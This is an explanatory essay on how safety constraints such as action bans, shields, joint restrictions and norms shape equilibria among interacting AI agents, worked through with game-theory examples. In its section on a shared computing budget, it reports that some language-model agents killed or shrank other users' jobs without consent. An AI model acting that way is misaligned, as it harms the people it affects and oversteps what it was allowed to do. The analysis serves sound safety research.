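# Can safety constraints on AI agents steer multi-agent systems toward cooperative equilibria?

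## What are cooperative equilibria, and what counts as a safety constraint?

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task by acting on its own, for example by sending messages, running code, spending money or steering a vehicle. Many agents now interact with one another, often on behalf of different people. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* calls these interactions "delegation games" and gives as examples virtual assistants scheduling a meeting and automated cars sharing a road network. Developers put limits on their agents by blocking certain commands, capping spending, or training a model to follow a rule. But *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers build and test most systems in isolation. A limit that works well for one agent may therefore have effects on a group that nobody checked for. Game theory, the mathematical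 study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is the usual tool for working out those effects.

A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for each player under every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that ranks outcomes by the player's own standard, which for an AI agent is the objective its designers gave it. A strategy can be a single action or a lottery over actions, called a mixed strategy. A best reply is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each strategy is a best reply to the others, so no player gains by changing only its own. An equilibrium is stable in this sense, but it can still be bad for every player.

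### Three games

Three small games cover most of what can go wrong between two players. In each, the players choose simultaneously and cannot make binding promises.

| Game | Both cooperate | Both defect | Lone defector | Lone cooperator | Equilibria without lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 each | 1 each | 5 | 0 | Both defect |
| Chicken | 7 each | 0 each | 9 | 3 | One defects, the other cooperates (two versions) |
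| Stag hunt (stag = cooperate, hare = defect) | 5 each | 2 each | 3 | −1 | Both hunt stag; both hunt hare |

Of the three puzzles, the prisoner's dilemma is the oldest in its modern form. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, its inventors, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story about prison sentences to make the idea accessible to psychologists. A player facing a cooperator gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, while a player facing a defector gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore better whatever the other player does, and the only equilibrium is mutual defection at 1 each, although both players would rather have 3. The obstacle is the temptation to defect, which trust does not remove, since a player who is certain that the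 other will cooperate still gains 2 by defecting.

In the game of Chicken, two drivers race toward each other, and cooperating means swerving. Duffy and Feltovich (2010) studied how people play it in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*. If the other driver swerves, driving on earns 9 and swerving earns 7. If the other drives on, swerving earns 3 and driving on causes a crash, which earns 0. So each player wants to do the opposite of what the other does. There are two equilibria in which neither player randomizes, and in each, one driver swerves and earns 3 while the other drives on and earns 9. The players disagree about which is better, so their difficulty is deciding who swerves. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each swerves with probability 0.6, earns 5.4 on average, and crashes 16% of the time. Mutual swerving has the highest total payoff, 14, but it is not stable, because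 either driver could earn 9 instead of 7 by driving on.

In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together or each catch a hare alone. *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chatterji and Acar, 2024) gives each hunter a payoff of 5 for a shared stag and 2 when both hunt hare, with a mixed equilibrium of 60% stag and 40% hare worth 2.6. These figures imply that when only one hunter goes for stag, that hunter gets −1 and the other gets 3. Hunting stag is the best choice if the other hunter is certain to do the same, since 5 is more than 3, but it is risky if the other might not. If the other hunter goes for stag with probability *p*, stag earns 6*p* − 1 on average and hare earns *p* + 2, so stag is the better choice only when *p* exceeds 0.6. A hunter who thinks the odds are even expects 2 from stag and 2.5 from hare, and so chooses hare.

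Chicken and the stag hunt both have several equilibria, and the definition of Nash equilibrium doesn't determine which one the players will reach. The problem of how a group comes to play one of them is called equilibrium selection. Players can fail to reach any equilibrium. In Chicken, two drivers who each expect the other to swerve will both drive straight and crash, even though each is following a strategy from some equilibrium. Players may be helped by a common signal that indicates what each should do (a correlation device) or by an outcome that stands out to all of them (a focal point).

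A cooperative equilibrium is an equilibrium that gives every player more than the other stable outcome the group might settle into. It need not benefit people outside the group. The stag hunt has a cooperative equilibrium, in which both players hunt stag, but the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken have none when played once. The only equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection, which leaves both players worse off than mutual cooperation would. In Chicken, moving from one equilibrium to the other helps one player and hurts the other.

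Cooperation can be an equilibrium when the prisoner's dilemma is repeated. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives the standard argument. If two players play the game repeatedly and care enough about later rounds, each can cooperate until the other first defects, and defect forever afterward. When both follow this strategy, called grim trigger, neither gains by deviating, and they cooperate in every round. But mutual defection in every round is still an equilibrium, and there are a vast number of others, so the players face the problem of selecting an equilibrium as well as the temptation to defect.

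"Steering agents toward cooperation" can mean at least two things. In a stag hunt, mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, and a constraint only has to get the players to choose it. A constraint has to change the game in a prisoner's dilemma played once, because mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium there.

### What a constraint acts on

A lone decision maker can never do better by losing an option, because it could have ignored that option anyway. In a game, losing an option can help a player because the others respond to what it can no longer do, but their responses can also hurt it. Whether a constraint helps or hurts the player depends largely on what it restricts.

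The simplest kind of safety constraint is an action restriction, which removes some of one agent's available actions or makes them much less likely. Chatterji and Acar give each of their learning agents a shield, a component that checks the agent's intended action against a rule. One of their shields for the stag hunt contains only the rule "do not play hare".

A joint restriction forbids a combination of actions even though each action is allowed on its own. For example, two warehouse robots may each be allowed to enter an aisle, but not at the same time. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) describes centralized shields that check a team's combined action. These shields need a component that receives every agent's chosen action before any agent acts. This is impossible when agents act separately, so designers have to split the joint rule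 into one rule per agent.

Splitting a joint rule into separate rules for each agent affects who gets what. Suppose the joint rule in Chicken is only that the two cars must not both drive on. To enforce it car by car, the designer must bar the first car, the second, or both from driving on. That choice determines who yields, which the joint rule left open.

Other constraints allow every action but limit the expected cost. In one approach that Amato covers, each agent has its own cost function and threshold, and training raises the team's reward while keeping each agent's expected cost below its threshold. An operator might require a delivery robot to average fewer than one collision per thousand trips, but any particular trip can still end in a collision. This gives the other players much weaker assurance than a shield does, because an agent can stay below its threshold on average and still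 behave badly in a given interaction.

A belief restriction limits what an agent may assume about how the others will act. For example, a car's planning software might have to assume that any other car at a junction could fail to stop. The software can still choose any maneuver, but its choices change because the best maneuver depends on what the other cars are assumed to do. In a stag hunt, the same caution, if it is strong enough, leads an agent to hunt hare because it must allow for the possibility that the others won't hunt stag.

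### What makes a constraint hold

The same rule can make one agent more predictable than another, depending on how it is enforced. Enforcing it in code constrains agents most firmly. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), language-model agents serve different researchers who share one overnight computing budget. In one version, the experimenters add a lead agent and give only that agent the tools to change jobs. The other agents can argue with the lead, but they have no command they could use to disobey it.

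Training changes what an agent tends to do. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on the American convention of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Nothing blocks either model from choosing the other side, but each has learned not to.

A written instruction is easier to change but relies more on the model's compliance. Paliskara and colleagues also simulate a fully booked clinic in which each patient has an agent. In one instruction, they tell every agent not to send an urgent patient to a waiting list or any other substitute for a same-day visit.

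Last, a penalty can enforce a constraint after an agent violates it. In a strategy called grim trigger, an agent might share spare computing time with another agent until the other takes time without sharing its own, and then never share with it again. The penalized action remains available, and the threat deters only an agent that expects to interact again.

Researchers define "safety" more or less broadly. In the work Amato surveys, it means avoiding specified outcomes, such as collisions or entry into a restricted area. He notes that discussions of AI safety also use the word for risks that arise when many systems interact. Chatterji and Acar use a still broader definition, which includes any formal specification of desired behavior, such as social norms and equilibrium conditions. Under their definition, "do not play hare" is a safety constraint in the stag hunt, even though catching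 a hare harms no one.

The answer depends on what counts as a safety constraint. If a rule that forbids every action except the cooperative one counts, then safety constraints can obviously produce cooperation, provided that the designer already knows which action is cooperative and can bind every agent. The harder and more useful case is a rule that is written to prevent a particular harm and affects cooperation only as a by-product.

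### Safe alone, unsafe together

Agents that behave well individually may not behave well as a group. Conitzer and Oesterheld show this with an eight-choice version of the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents jointly provide a service, and each picks a quality from 0 to 7 for its own part. The service is only as good as its weaker part, and humanity cares only about that overall quality. Each agent cares about it too, but also gets a bonus of 4 points for choosing the lower quality, or 2 points if they tie. If both choose 7, each earns 9. If one drops to 6, it earns 10. The other then does best by dropping to 5, and so on down. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, which gives the worst possible service and earns each agent 2 points. Neither agent's payoff ever differs from humanity's by more than 4, and a finer scale of qualities can make the misalignment as small as one likes.

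Agents can fail to cooperate even when none of them is tempted to defect. Hammond and colleagues trained two driving models on different conventions for letting an emergency vehicle through. Both models had the same aim, and either convention is safe among drivers who share it, but together the models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes. Copies of the base model without this training failed in 2 of 40. The experiment is small and the model is several generations old. Hammond and colleagues expect better communication to remove many failures of this sort, except in split-second decisions, where there is no time to communicate.

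*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that no method of approving agents one at a time can admit every safe pair and exclude every unsafe one. The paper defines an agent as safe if it never runs a program from a forbidden set. It constructs senders, each of which transmits one fixed number, and receivers, each of which runs a forbidden program if its own number arrives. Each agent is safe by itself. Sender 1 with receiver 2 is a safe pair, and so is sender 2 with receiver 1. A list of approved agents that admits both pairs must contain all four agents, so it also admits sender 1 with receiver 1, which is unsafe. The proof concerns forbidden programs and does not involve payoffs, and it does not show how often real agents form unsafe pairs.

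The best evidence for current models comes from the shared computing budget in *Worse Together*. Teams of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with one agent per researcher and a channel for messages, achieved 30% of the best possible value, while a single Opus 5 agent serving all the researchers achieved 64%. The Opus agents never killed or shrank another researcher's job without consent. The shortfall does not match any of the three games exactly, because part of it came from agents doing nothing. In teams of the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen.

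Agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and Alibaba's Qwen were less polite and often killed or downsized other users' jobs. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher than episodes of the same scenario without it. This is only a correlation, and users would not want their own jobs treated this way. Still, "never touch another user's job" is a very natural safety rule for a single agent, and in this setting it may well leave the group worse off.

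## Is a restriction a correlation device, a focal point or something else?

A rule that stops an agent from touching another user's job removes one of the agent's possible actions. A group can also reach a better outcome with every action still available, by acting on a common signal (a correlation device) or by settling on an outcome that stands out (a focal point). These mechanisms are easy to confuse because traffic lights and rules of the road combine all three. They differ in why players comply, and that determines whether a developer can rely on the outcome when an agent is able to disobey.

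### Correlated equilibrium

In Chicken, each driver either drives on (D) or swerves (C), and (D,C) means the first driver drives on and the second swerves. In the mixed equilibrium the drivers randomize separately, so they crash 16% of the time. If they instead both watch a single coin toss and play (D,C) after heads and (C,D) after tails, they never crash, and each averages 6 instead of 5.4. Neither has a reason to deviate after seeing the coin, because the driver who is meant to swerve would get 0 instead of 3 by driving on.

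In a 1974 article, the game theorist Robert Aumann showed that players can do better still if each sees only part of the signal. Forges and Ray (2024) review that article in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, and Duffy and Feltovich apply its device to this version of Chicken. A machine picks X, Y or Z with probability one third each. The first driver learns only whether the machine picked X, and the second learns only whether it picked Z. Each drives on if the answer is yes. The result is (D,C) after X, (C,C) after Y and (C,D) after Z.

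If the first driver learns that the machine picked X, she knows the second driver will swerve, so she earns 9 by driving on and would earn 7 by swerving. If she learns that it did not pick X, she considers Y and Z equally likely. Swerving then earns her 7 or 3, an average of 5, while driving on earns 9 or 0, an average of 4.5. She does better by following the plan in both cases, and the same is true of the second driver. Each driver earns an average of (9 + 7 + 3)/3, or about 6.33.

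Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, restated the idea in a form that is easier to calculate with. A correlation device draws a combination of actions from a distribution that all the players know, then privately sends each player its own part of the combination as a recommendation. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if each player does at least as well by following its recommendation as by doing anything else, provided that the others follow theirs. For two players, the condition on a player who receives action *a* and considers action *a′* instead is

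Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) × [*u*(*a*, *b*) − *u*(*a′*, *b*)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the other player's actions *b*, *p* is the probability that the device draws that combination, and *u* is the player's payoff. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which one player's recommendation carries no information about the other's.

In Chicken there are four such conditions. Take a first driver who receives D. Weighting each case by its probability, driving on earns 9*p*(DC) and swerving earns 7*p*(DC) + 3*p*(DD), so the driver obeys if 2*p*(DC) ≥ 3*p*(DD). If the driver receives C, swerving earns 7*p*(CC) + 3*p*(CD) and driving on earns 9*p*(CC), so the driver obeys if 3*p*(CD) ≥ 2*p*(CC). The second driver's conditions are the same with *p*(DC) and *p*(CD) swapped:

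- 2*p*(DC) ≥ 3*p*(DD) and 2*p*(CD) ≥ 3*p*(DD), for drivers who receive D;
- 3*p*(CD) ≥ 2*p*(CC) and 3*p*(DC) ≥ 2*p*(CC), for drivers who receive C.

If (D,C), (C,D) and (C,C) each have probability 1/3, the D conditions become 2/3 ≥ 0 and the C conditions become 1 ≥ 2/3, so all four hold.

The C conditions limit how often the device can recommend mutual swerving, because a driver told to swerve will do so only if the other is likely enough to drive on. A device that treats the drivers alike can recommend mutual swerving at most three times in seven, which gives each driver an average of 6.43. As long as the drivers are free to disobey, no device can give both of them the 7 that mutual swerving pays.

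The uncertainty is also essential. If both drivers could see the machine's full output, then after Y each would know that the other would swerve, and each would drive on. A fully public signal can only choose among Nash equilibria, so in Chicken it can give the drivers at most 6 each if it treats them alike. *Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices* (Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues, 2024) compares the two kinds of device in a version of Chicken where both devices give the same payoff, and reports that people followed 78% of public recommendations and 72% of private ones.

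A correlated equilibrium can also be bad for everyone. Duffy and Feltovich describe a device that draws (D,C) and (C,D) with probability 0.4 each and the crash with probability 0.2. A driver told to play D has a one-in-three chance of crashing, but still expects more from driving on (6) than from swerving (5.67). So both drivers obey, and each averages 4.8, less than if they ignored the device and played the mixed equilibrium.

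No correlation device can make cooperating worthwhile in a prisoner's dilemma played once, because defecting is better whatever the other player does. In Aumann's example, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, while a lone defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets nothing. If the players tossed a coin to decide who defects alone, each would average 3, but the player chosen to cooperate would gain by defecting too.

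### Focal points

A focal point lets people coordinate without a device that draws recommendations for them. Thomas Schelling (1980) set out the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. He describes a couple who lose each other in a department store without having agreed on where to meet. Each tries to think of a place that both will find obvious and will expect the other to find obvious. Schelling calls such a place a focal point for "each person's expectation of what the other expects him to expect". It has to be unique as well as conspicuous, so the lost-and-found office is no help if the store has several.

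Focal points still work when the players disagree about which outcome is best. In one of Schelling's informal trials, two people won money only if they named the same side of a coin without talking. Heads paid the first person $3 and the second $2, and tails paid the reverse. Of the 22 people in the second role, 15 chose heads, although tails would have paid them more, because they expected their partners to choose heads. Schelling also imagines a sign on the wall with instructions on which letter to choose when in doubt. The sign helps the players as soon as each knows that the other has seen it, even if they don't trust or like whoever put it up.

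McAdams (2000), in *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, extends the idea of focal points to legal rules. A government that announces "drive on the right" without threatening a penalty may still get people to do so, since a driver who expects others to keep right wants to keep right too. McAdams contrasts this with the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation requires changing the payoffs.

Correlation devices depend on something like a focal point. Duffy and Feltovich note that adding a device leaves all the old equilibria in place, since a player who expects the other to ignore the recommendations has no reason to follow them. In Chicken, the device can coordinate the drivers only if each expects the other to obey it.

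### Four tests

| | Makes some deviations impossible? | Needs a common source of signals? | Decides who yields in Chicken? | Works if players may ignore it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action restriction | Yes | No | Only if it treats the drivers differently | Only if the outcome it aims at is already an equilibrium |
| Correlation device | No | Yes, though each player may see only part of the output | Yes, by chance | Yes, if the distribution meets the inequalities |
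| Focal point | No | No, but the players must notice the same feature | Yes, if the feature distinguishes the drivers | Yes, if the outcome is an equilibrium |

The last column matters most for AI agents, because developers often can't be sure that an agent will comply. Consider the rule "the first driver must swerve". If software enforces it, the first driver has no other option and the second does best by driving on. If nobody enforces it, the rule can still work, in effect as a focal point. Both drivers have read it, and because (C,D) is an equilibrium, each has a reason to play its part if it expects the other to do the same. *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance* (McAdams and Nadler, 2003) supports this with experiments in which messages that highlighted one equilibrium of Chicken tended to produce it, even when an openly random process had chosen the message.

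By contrast, the rule "neither driver may drive on" needs enforcement. Each driver gets 7 when it is enforced, but without enforcement a driver who expects the other to obey gains 2 by breaking it. A rule against defecting in the prisoner's dilemma needs enforcement for the same reason. In the stag hunt, the rule "do not play hare" needs no enforcement once each hunter is more than 60% sure that the other will go for stag.

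The same rule can therefore belong in different rows of the table. If it is a line in a prompt that the model can override, it works at best as a focal point, and only if the other agents know about it. If it is a shield that blocks the action, it is a restriction, but the other agents still have to know about it for it to guide their choices. If the second driver doesn't know that the first car's software can't drive on, the ban prevents a crash but gives the second driver no new reason to choose either action.

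### Separate and joint restrictions

Separate bans on each car can't prevent the crash in Chicken while leaving every other outcome available. To keep both (D,C) and (C,D) available, each car must be permitted to drive on, but then both cars can drive on at the same moment. Separate rules give each agent a list of permitted actions and allow every combination of actions from those lists, so they can't exclude (D,D) alone.

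Barring one car from driving on gives it a payoff of 3 and the other car 9, while barring both gives each car 7, which is the highest combined payoff in this game. But barring both works well only if mutual yielding is a good outcome. If two warehouse robots can never enter an aisle, they won't collide there, but they can't fetch anything from it.

A softer shield, which makes driving on less likely without ruling it out, has the same problem. Suppose each car may drive on at most 10% of the time, and the two randomize independently. Driving on gives a higher payoff than swerving whenever the other car drives on less than 40% of the time, so both cars drive on the full 10% of the time. They crash in 1% of encounters and get an average payoff of 6.75 each. The engineer can lower the crash rate by lowering the caps, but it reaches zero only when at least one car never drives on. The average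 looks good only because the payoff table makes a crash just 3 points worse than swerving alone.

A joint restriction forbids the combination (D,D) itself. What one driver may do then depends on what the other does, so the ordinary definition of equilibrium, which gives each player a fixed set of options, no longer fits. The usual replacement is generalized Nash equilibrium. *Constrained Correlated Equilibria* (2023) defines this as a permitted combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing its own strategy to another that keeps the combination permitted. *Four Lectures on Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems in Finite Dimensions* (Pang, 2019) traces the idea to a 1952 paper by the economist Gerard Debreu, and a survey by Facchinei and Kanzow (2007) describes its spread from economics to many other fields.

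Engineers already use generalized Nash equilibrium for cars. In *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2026), the automated car and a nearby vehicle share limits on safety, motion and road geometry, so the maneuvers feasible for each depend on what the other does. The planner searches for a pair of maneuvers in which each is the best reply to the other among those the other leaves feasible.

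In Chicken, forbidding the crash removes the mixed equilibrium, which includes crashes, but leaves both pure equilibria, (D,C) and (C,D). In (D,C), the first driver would lose 2 by swerving, and the second isn't allowed to drive on and wouldn't want to. The same holds in (C,D) with the roles reversed. (C,C) is permitted but still unstable, because the ban still lets either driver gain by driving on while the other swerves. The joint ban therefore doesn't help the drivers choose between the two pure equilibria.

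Joint restrictions can even create new equilibrium selection problems. Suppose two agents share computing time, each always wants more, and the only rule is that their total may not exceed 10 units. A split of 5 and 5 is a generalized equilibrium, but so is 9 and 1, because neither agent can take more without breaking the rule. The same is true of every split that uses all 10 units, so the cap prevents overload but doesn't ensure a fair division.

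The definition also has a practical gap. Two drivers who choose at the same time can both drive on, even if the permitted set excludes that outcome. *Constrained Correlated Equilibria* acknowledges this and lists agreements, self-restriction and external enforcement as the usual answers, but doesn't pursue the problem further. Designers of AI agents will have to address it before long. External enforcement requires something like Amato's centralized shields, which check the agents' combined action. Self-restriction requires each agent to predict the others well enough to know which of its own actions are currently safe.

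### Red lights

A shared signal can also enforce a joint ban. Suppose a traffic light shows red to exactly one car at a time, and the law forbids a car facing red to drive on. At any moment, this is a separate ban on one car. The car facing red must stop, the other can stop or drive on, and neither combination leads to a crash. Because the ban switches between the cars according to a signal both can observe, both get to drive on over time without crashing, which fixed bans could not achieve.

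In the terms of the table, a red light is a correlation device with enforcement added. If it gives each car the green half the time, it produces (D,C) and (C,D) with probability one half each, and each driver gets 6 on average, as with the coin toss. The inequalities hold, so drivers would obey it without police. A driver who runs a red light meets a car with a green light and gets 0 instead of 3. Enforcement is a backup for drivers who are impatient, misread the signal, or have different payoffs from those in the table.

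The choice of signal also determines who benefits. A fair traffic light shares the advantage, while a rule such as "the larger vehicle goes first" always favors the same party. That rule is just as stable, because playing (D,C) every time is a Nash equilibrium. A developer who writes such a rule to prevent collisions therefore also decides who gets the advantage.

### Outcomes that only binding rules sustain

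Enforcement is needed when the inequalities fail. Duffy and Feltovich include a device that draws (C,C) with probability 0.8 and (D,C) and (C,D) with probability 0.1 each. If both drivers follow it, each earns 0.8 × 7 + 0.1 × 9 + 0.1 × 3 = 6.8, more than in any correlated equilibrium that treats the drivers alike. But the device fails the C condition, which requires 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 to be at least 2 × 0.8 = 1.6.

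When a driver receives C, the probability that the other driver also received C is 8/9. Against an obedient partner, swerving then earns an average of 6.56, while driving on earns an average of 8. The driver therefore does best to ignore the device and always drive on, which earns an average of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 and leaves the obedient partner with 2.7. If both drivers always drive on, they crash every time and earn nothing.

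Agents might choose to bind themselves. Forges and Ray discuss coarse correlated equilibrium, a looser concept than correlated equilibrium, in which each player decides before seeing any recommendation whether to commit to the device or choose its own action. A player that commits can't later disobey a particular recommendation. Forges and Ray give a game with three actions per player whose only correlated equilibrium gives each player a payoff of 3. Both players would nevertheless commit to a device that gives each of them 4, because a player that chose its own action while the other was committed would get at most 2.67.

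Optional commitment to a correlation device doesn't help in Chicken. Forges and Ray point out that when each player has only two actions, the coarse correlated equilibria are the same as the ordinary correlated equilibria. If the second driver commits to the 0.8 device, the first gets 6.8 by committing too and 8.1 by staying out and driving on. Optional commitment therefore fails, and the 6.8 outcome needs a rule that neither driver can decline while the other is bound by it.

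A binding restriction can hold agents to an outcome that each of them would otherwise abandon, whereas correlation devices and focal points only work with outcomes that agents already want to stick to. Relying on a restriction also leaves the group exposed to defection if it is less binding than its designers thought.

### Social norms as correlation devices

Some theorists think social norms work like traffic lights. Herbert Gintis describes a norm as the "choreographer" of a correlated equilibrium. On this view, a norm such as "first come, first served" links people's behavior to something they can all observe, the order of arrival, and each person follows it out of self-interest because the others do. If so, a developer who trains agents to follow a norm may be giving them a correlation device without taking any actions away.

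The argument relies on a theorem in Aumann's 1987 paper. Suppose players start with the same beliefs about how likely each state of the world is (a common prior), differ only in what they have learned since, and always choose the best action given their information. The overall pattern of their actions is then a correlated equilibrium, even if nobody designed a correlation device. Gintis considers correlated equilibrium a more natural concept than Nash equilibrium because rational players with a common prior need not reach one.

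Puelma Touzel (2026) makes the idea precise in *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas*, which restates a 2019 theory by Morsky and Akçay for reinforcement learning researchers. A norm here consists of a prescription for how the player should respond to each signal and a description of how the opponent will respond. The norm is rational if the prescription is a best reply to the description. In Chicken there are 16 such norms, including "stop on red and go on green", its exact opposite, and several versions of "always go". With the payoffs used here, Puelma Touzel's condition allows signals to recommend mutual swerving at most 3/7 of the time, the same ceiling the inequalities gave.

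Puelma Touzel then asks which norm would spread in a population where agents meet at random and copy whoever is earning more. If the signals recommend mutual swerving half the time, the whole population ends up following them from the vast majority of starting points. If they recommend it only a fifth of the time, a large share of starting points lead the population to do the opposite of what the signals recommend. For an ordinary traffic light, which never shows red to both cars, "red means go" works exactly as well as "red means stop", so which meaning agents adopt depends on history or prominence rather than payoffs.

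The common prior assumption is a bigger weakness. *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* (Hédoin, 2016) calls it controversial. Aumann himself shows how much depends on it with a zero-sum game in which two players with different priors can both act rationally on their own beliefs and each expect to win 3. Without a common prior, nearly any behavior can count as rational, and the theorem no longer explains why a group should settle on a workable norm. Copies of one AI model plausibly come closer to a common prior than people do, but agents from different developers may not.

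The two driving models that Hammond and colleagues trained show what can happen in that case. Each had a sensible rule for emergency vehicles but was wrong about what the other driver would do. Whether agents should assume that others share their norms is a separate problem, but these failures fit the theory well.

The choreographer view is convincing for norms about who goes first and which side to keep to, but it doesn't fit norms against exploiting others, such as "keep your promises" and "don't take more than your share". These norms matter most when someone can gain by breaking them, as a player gains by defecting in a prisoner's dilemma played once. No signal can make them self-enforcing in such cases, for the reason Aumann gives in his own example. People who keep them anyway must be responding to something that changes their payoffs, such as punishment, reputation in later encounters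 or guilt. To keep these norms, an AI agent needs either a stake in what happens afterward or a restriction it can't get around.

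## When does forbidding an action lead to cooperation in a single encounter?

The simplest restriction to analyze is a ban that binds every player in a game played once. Let *S*ᵢ be the set of actions open to player *i*, and let *X*ᵢ be the smaller set that the ban permits. If the original game has a Nash equilibrium in which every player uses only permitted actions, it remains an equilibrium under the ban. In the original game, no action in *S*ᵢ would give player *i* a higher payoff as long as the others keep to their equilibrium strategies. Every action in *X*ᵢ is also in *S*ᵢ, so no permitted action would either.

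The argument also works for correlated equilibria, because a ban only reduces the number of alternatives that each recommended action must match or outperform. *Polyequilibrium* (Milchtaich, 2019) proves a more general version for sets of strategies.

The reverse does not hold. An outcome may be an equilibrium under the ban only because the ban removed an action that some player would have gained by switching to. Once enforcement stops, that player can gain by switching, so the outcome is no longer an equilibrium.

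### The three games under a ban

In the stag hunt, banning hare hunting removes the equilibrium in which both players hunt hare and the mixed equilibrium, since both involve hunting hare. Mutual stag hunting remains, so the ban selects an equilibrium of the original game, which can persist after the ban is lifted.

No equilibrium survives a ban on defection in the prisoner's dilemma or a ban on driving on in Chicken, because every equilibrium of those games uses the forbidden action. Mutual cooperation and mutual swerving are equilibria only while the ban lasts, which is why both bans need enforcement. (Binding only one driver leaves an old equilibrium standing, but raises the question of who would accept the ban.)

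Suppose a shield catches a fraction *q* of attempted defections and turns them into cooperation. Against a cooperator, an attempt then earns an average of 3*q* + 5(1 − *q*), or 5 − 2*q*. For any *q* below 1, this is more than the 3 that cooperating earns. A shield that catches 99% of attempts therefore limits the damage, but a self-interested agent will keep trying to defect unless it is penalized for trying.

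In the stag hunt, a much less reliable shield is enough. If it turns more than 60% of hare attempts into stag, each hunter faces a partner who hunts stag more than 60% of the time, whatever the partner intends. Stag is then the better choice, so two hunters who know this have no reason to attempt hare.

### Bans that need no enforcement

*Strategy subsets closed under rational behavior* (Basu and Weibull, 1991) gives a general test for whether players would obey a ban voluntarily. Each player has a set of permitted actions and expects the others to stick to theirs, but may hold any belief about which permitted actions the others will choose. If every best reply to every such belief is itself permitted, for every player, the set is closed under rational behavior, or "curb". A player who expects the others to obey then has no reason to break the ban.

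Allowing both hunters only stag passes the test, because the best reply to stag is stag. Allowing only cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fails, as does allowing only swerving in Chicken, because the best reply in each case is the forbidden action. Basu and Weibull also show that an equilibrium of the game restricted to a curb set is an equilibrium of the full game, because the set contains every best reply to the actions in it. A ban that passes the test therefore creates no equilibria that depend on enforcement.

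Such a ban need not dictate a single outcome. In one of Basu and Weibull's examples, the first player picks a row, the second picks a column, and each cell gives their payoffs in that order:

| | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Middle | 0, 0 | 2, 3 | 3, 2 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 3, 2 | 2, 3 |

Top and Left together form an equilibrium where each player gets 1, and neither can gain by switching alone. If Top and Left are forbidden, each player gets 2 or 3 in every remaining cell, and an average of 2.5 in the equilibrium where both randomize evenly. A player who alone goes back to the forbidden row or column gets 0. The designer doesn't need to know which of the four remaining cells the players will end up in, and couldn't predict it, since in each cell one player would rather switch.

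The test is a little too strict when there are ties. If a player could break the ban without gaining or losing anything, the permitted set isn't curb, though the ban may well hold in practice. Milchtaich proposes a condition that allows ties. For each forbidden action, the player must have a permitted one that does at least as well against anything the others may still do. Under this condition, too, every equilibrium of the restricted game is an equilibrium of the full one.

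Both tests assume, without explanation, that each player expects the others to obey. In the stag hunt, both hunters choosing hare is also a curb set, and the ban moves them from that set to the one where both choose stag. Agents that keep switching to a best reply to one another's recent behavior will then never leave, so a developer could in principle enforce such a ban for a while and then drop it.

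### Braess's paradox

Closing a road can shorten everyone's trip. The mathematician Dietrich Braess described this effect in 1968. In a common illustration, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End. One route runs through town A and the other through town B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End are narrow, and each takes *T*/100 minutes when *T* drivers use it. The roads from A to End and from Start to B are wide, and each always takes 45 minutes. In equilibrium the drivers split evenly, and each trip takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

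Now suppose the city builds a shortcut from A to B that takes no time. Even with all 4,000 drivers on it, a narrow road takes 40 minutes, which is less than 45. Every driver therefore does best to take the narrow road to A, the shortcut to B and the other narrow road to End, whatever the rest do. All 4,000 do this, so each trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who returns to one of the old routes needs 85.

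Closing the shortcut saves everyone 15 minutes. But the 65-minute outcome is not an equilibrium while the shortcut is open, because a single driver who took the shortcut while the others kept to the old routes would arrive in about 40 minutes. A sign asking drivers to stay off the shortcut won't solve this 4,000-player prisoner's dilemma, so the city needs a barrier. For software agents, the equivalent is to remove a tool rather than tell the agents not to use it.

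Letting exactly 500 drivers use the shortcut would be slightly better than a complete ban. Those drivers would need 45 minutes and the others 67.5, for an average of 64.7, compared with 65 under the ban. But the city would have to choose the 500 and keep everyone else out.

Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues (2009), in *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks*, tested whether people fall into this trap when they have money at stake. They do, and experience makes it worse. Participants converged on the equilibrium routes in the larger network even though their earnings fell sharply. Two members of the same team, Gisches and Rapoport (2010), describe the simplest version in *Degrading network capacity may improve performance*, where each of 18 commuters has an equilibrium travel cost of 300 without the extra link and 360 with it. Groups played 40 rounds on each network, and the order of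 the networks did not affect their route choices.

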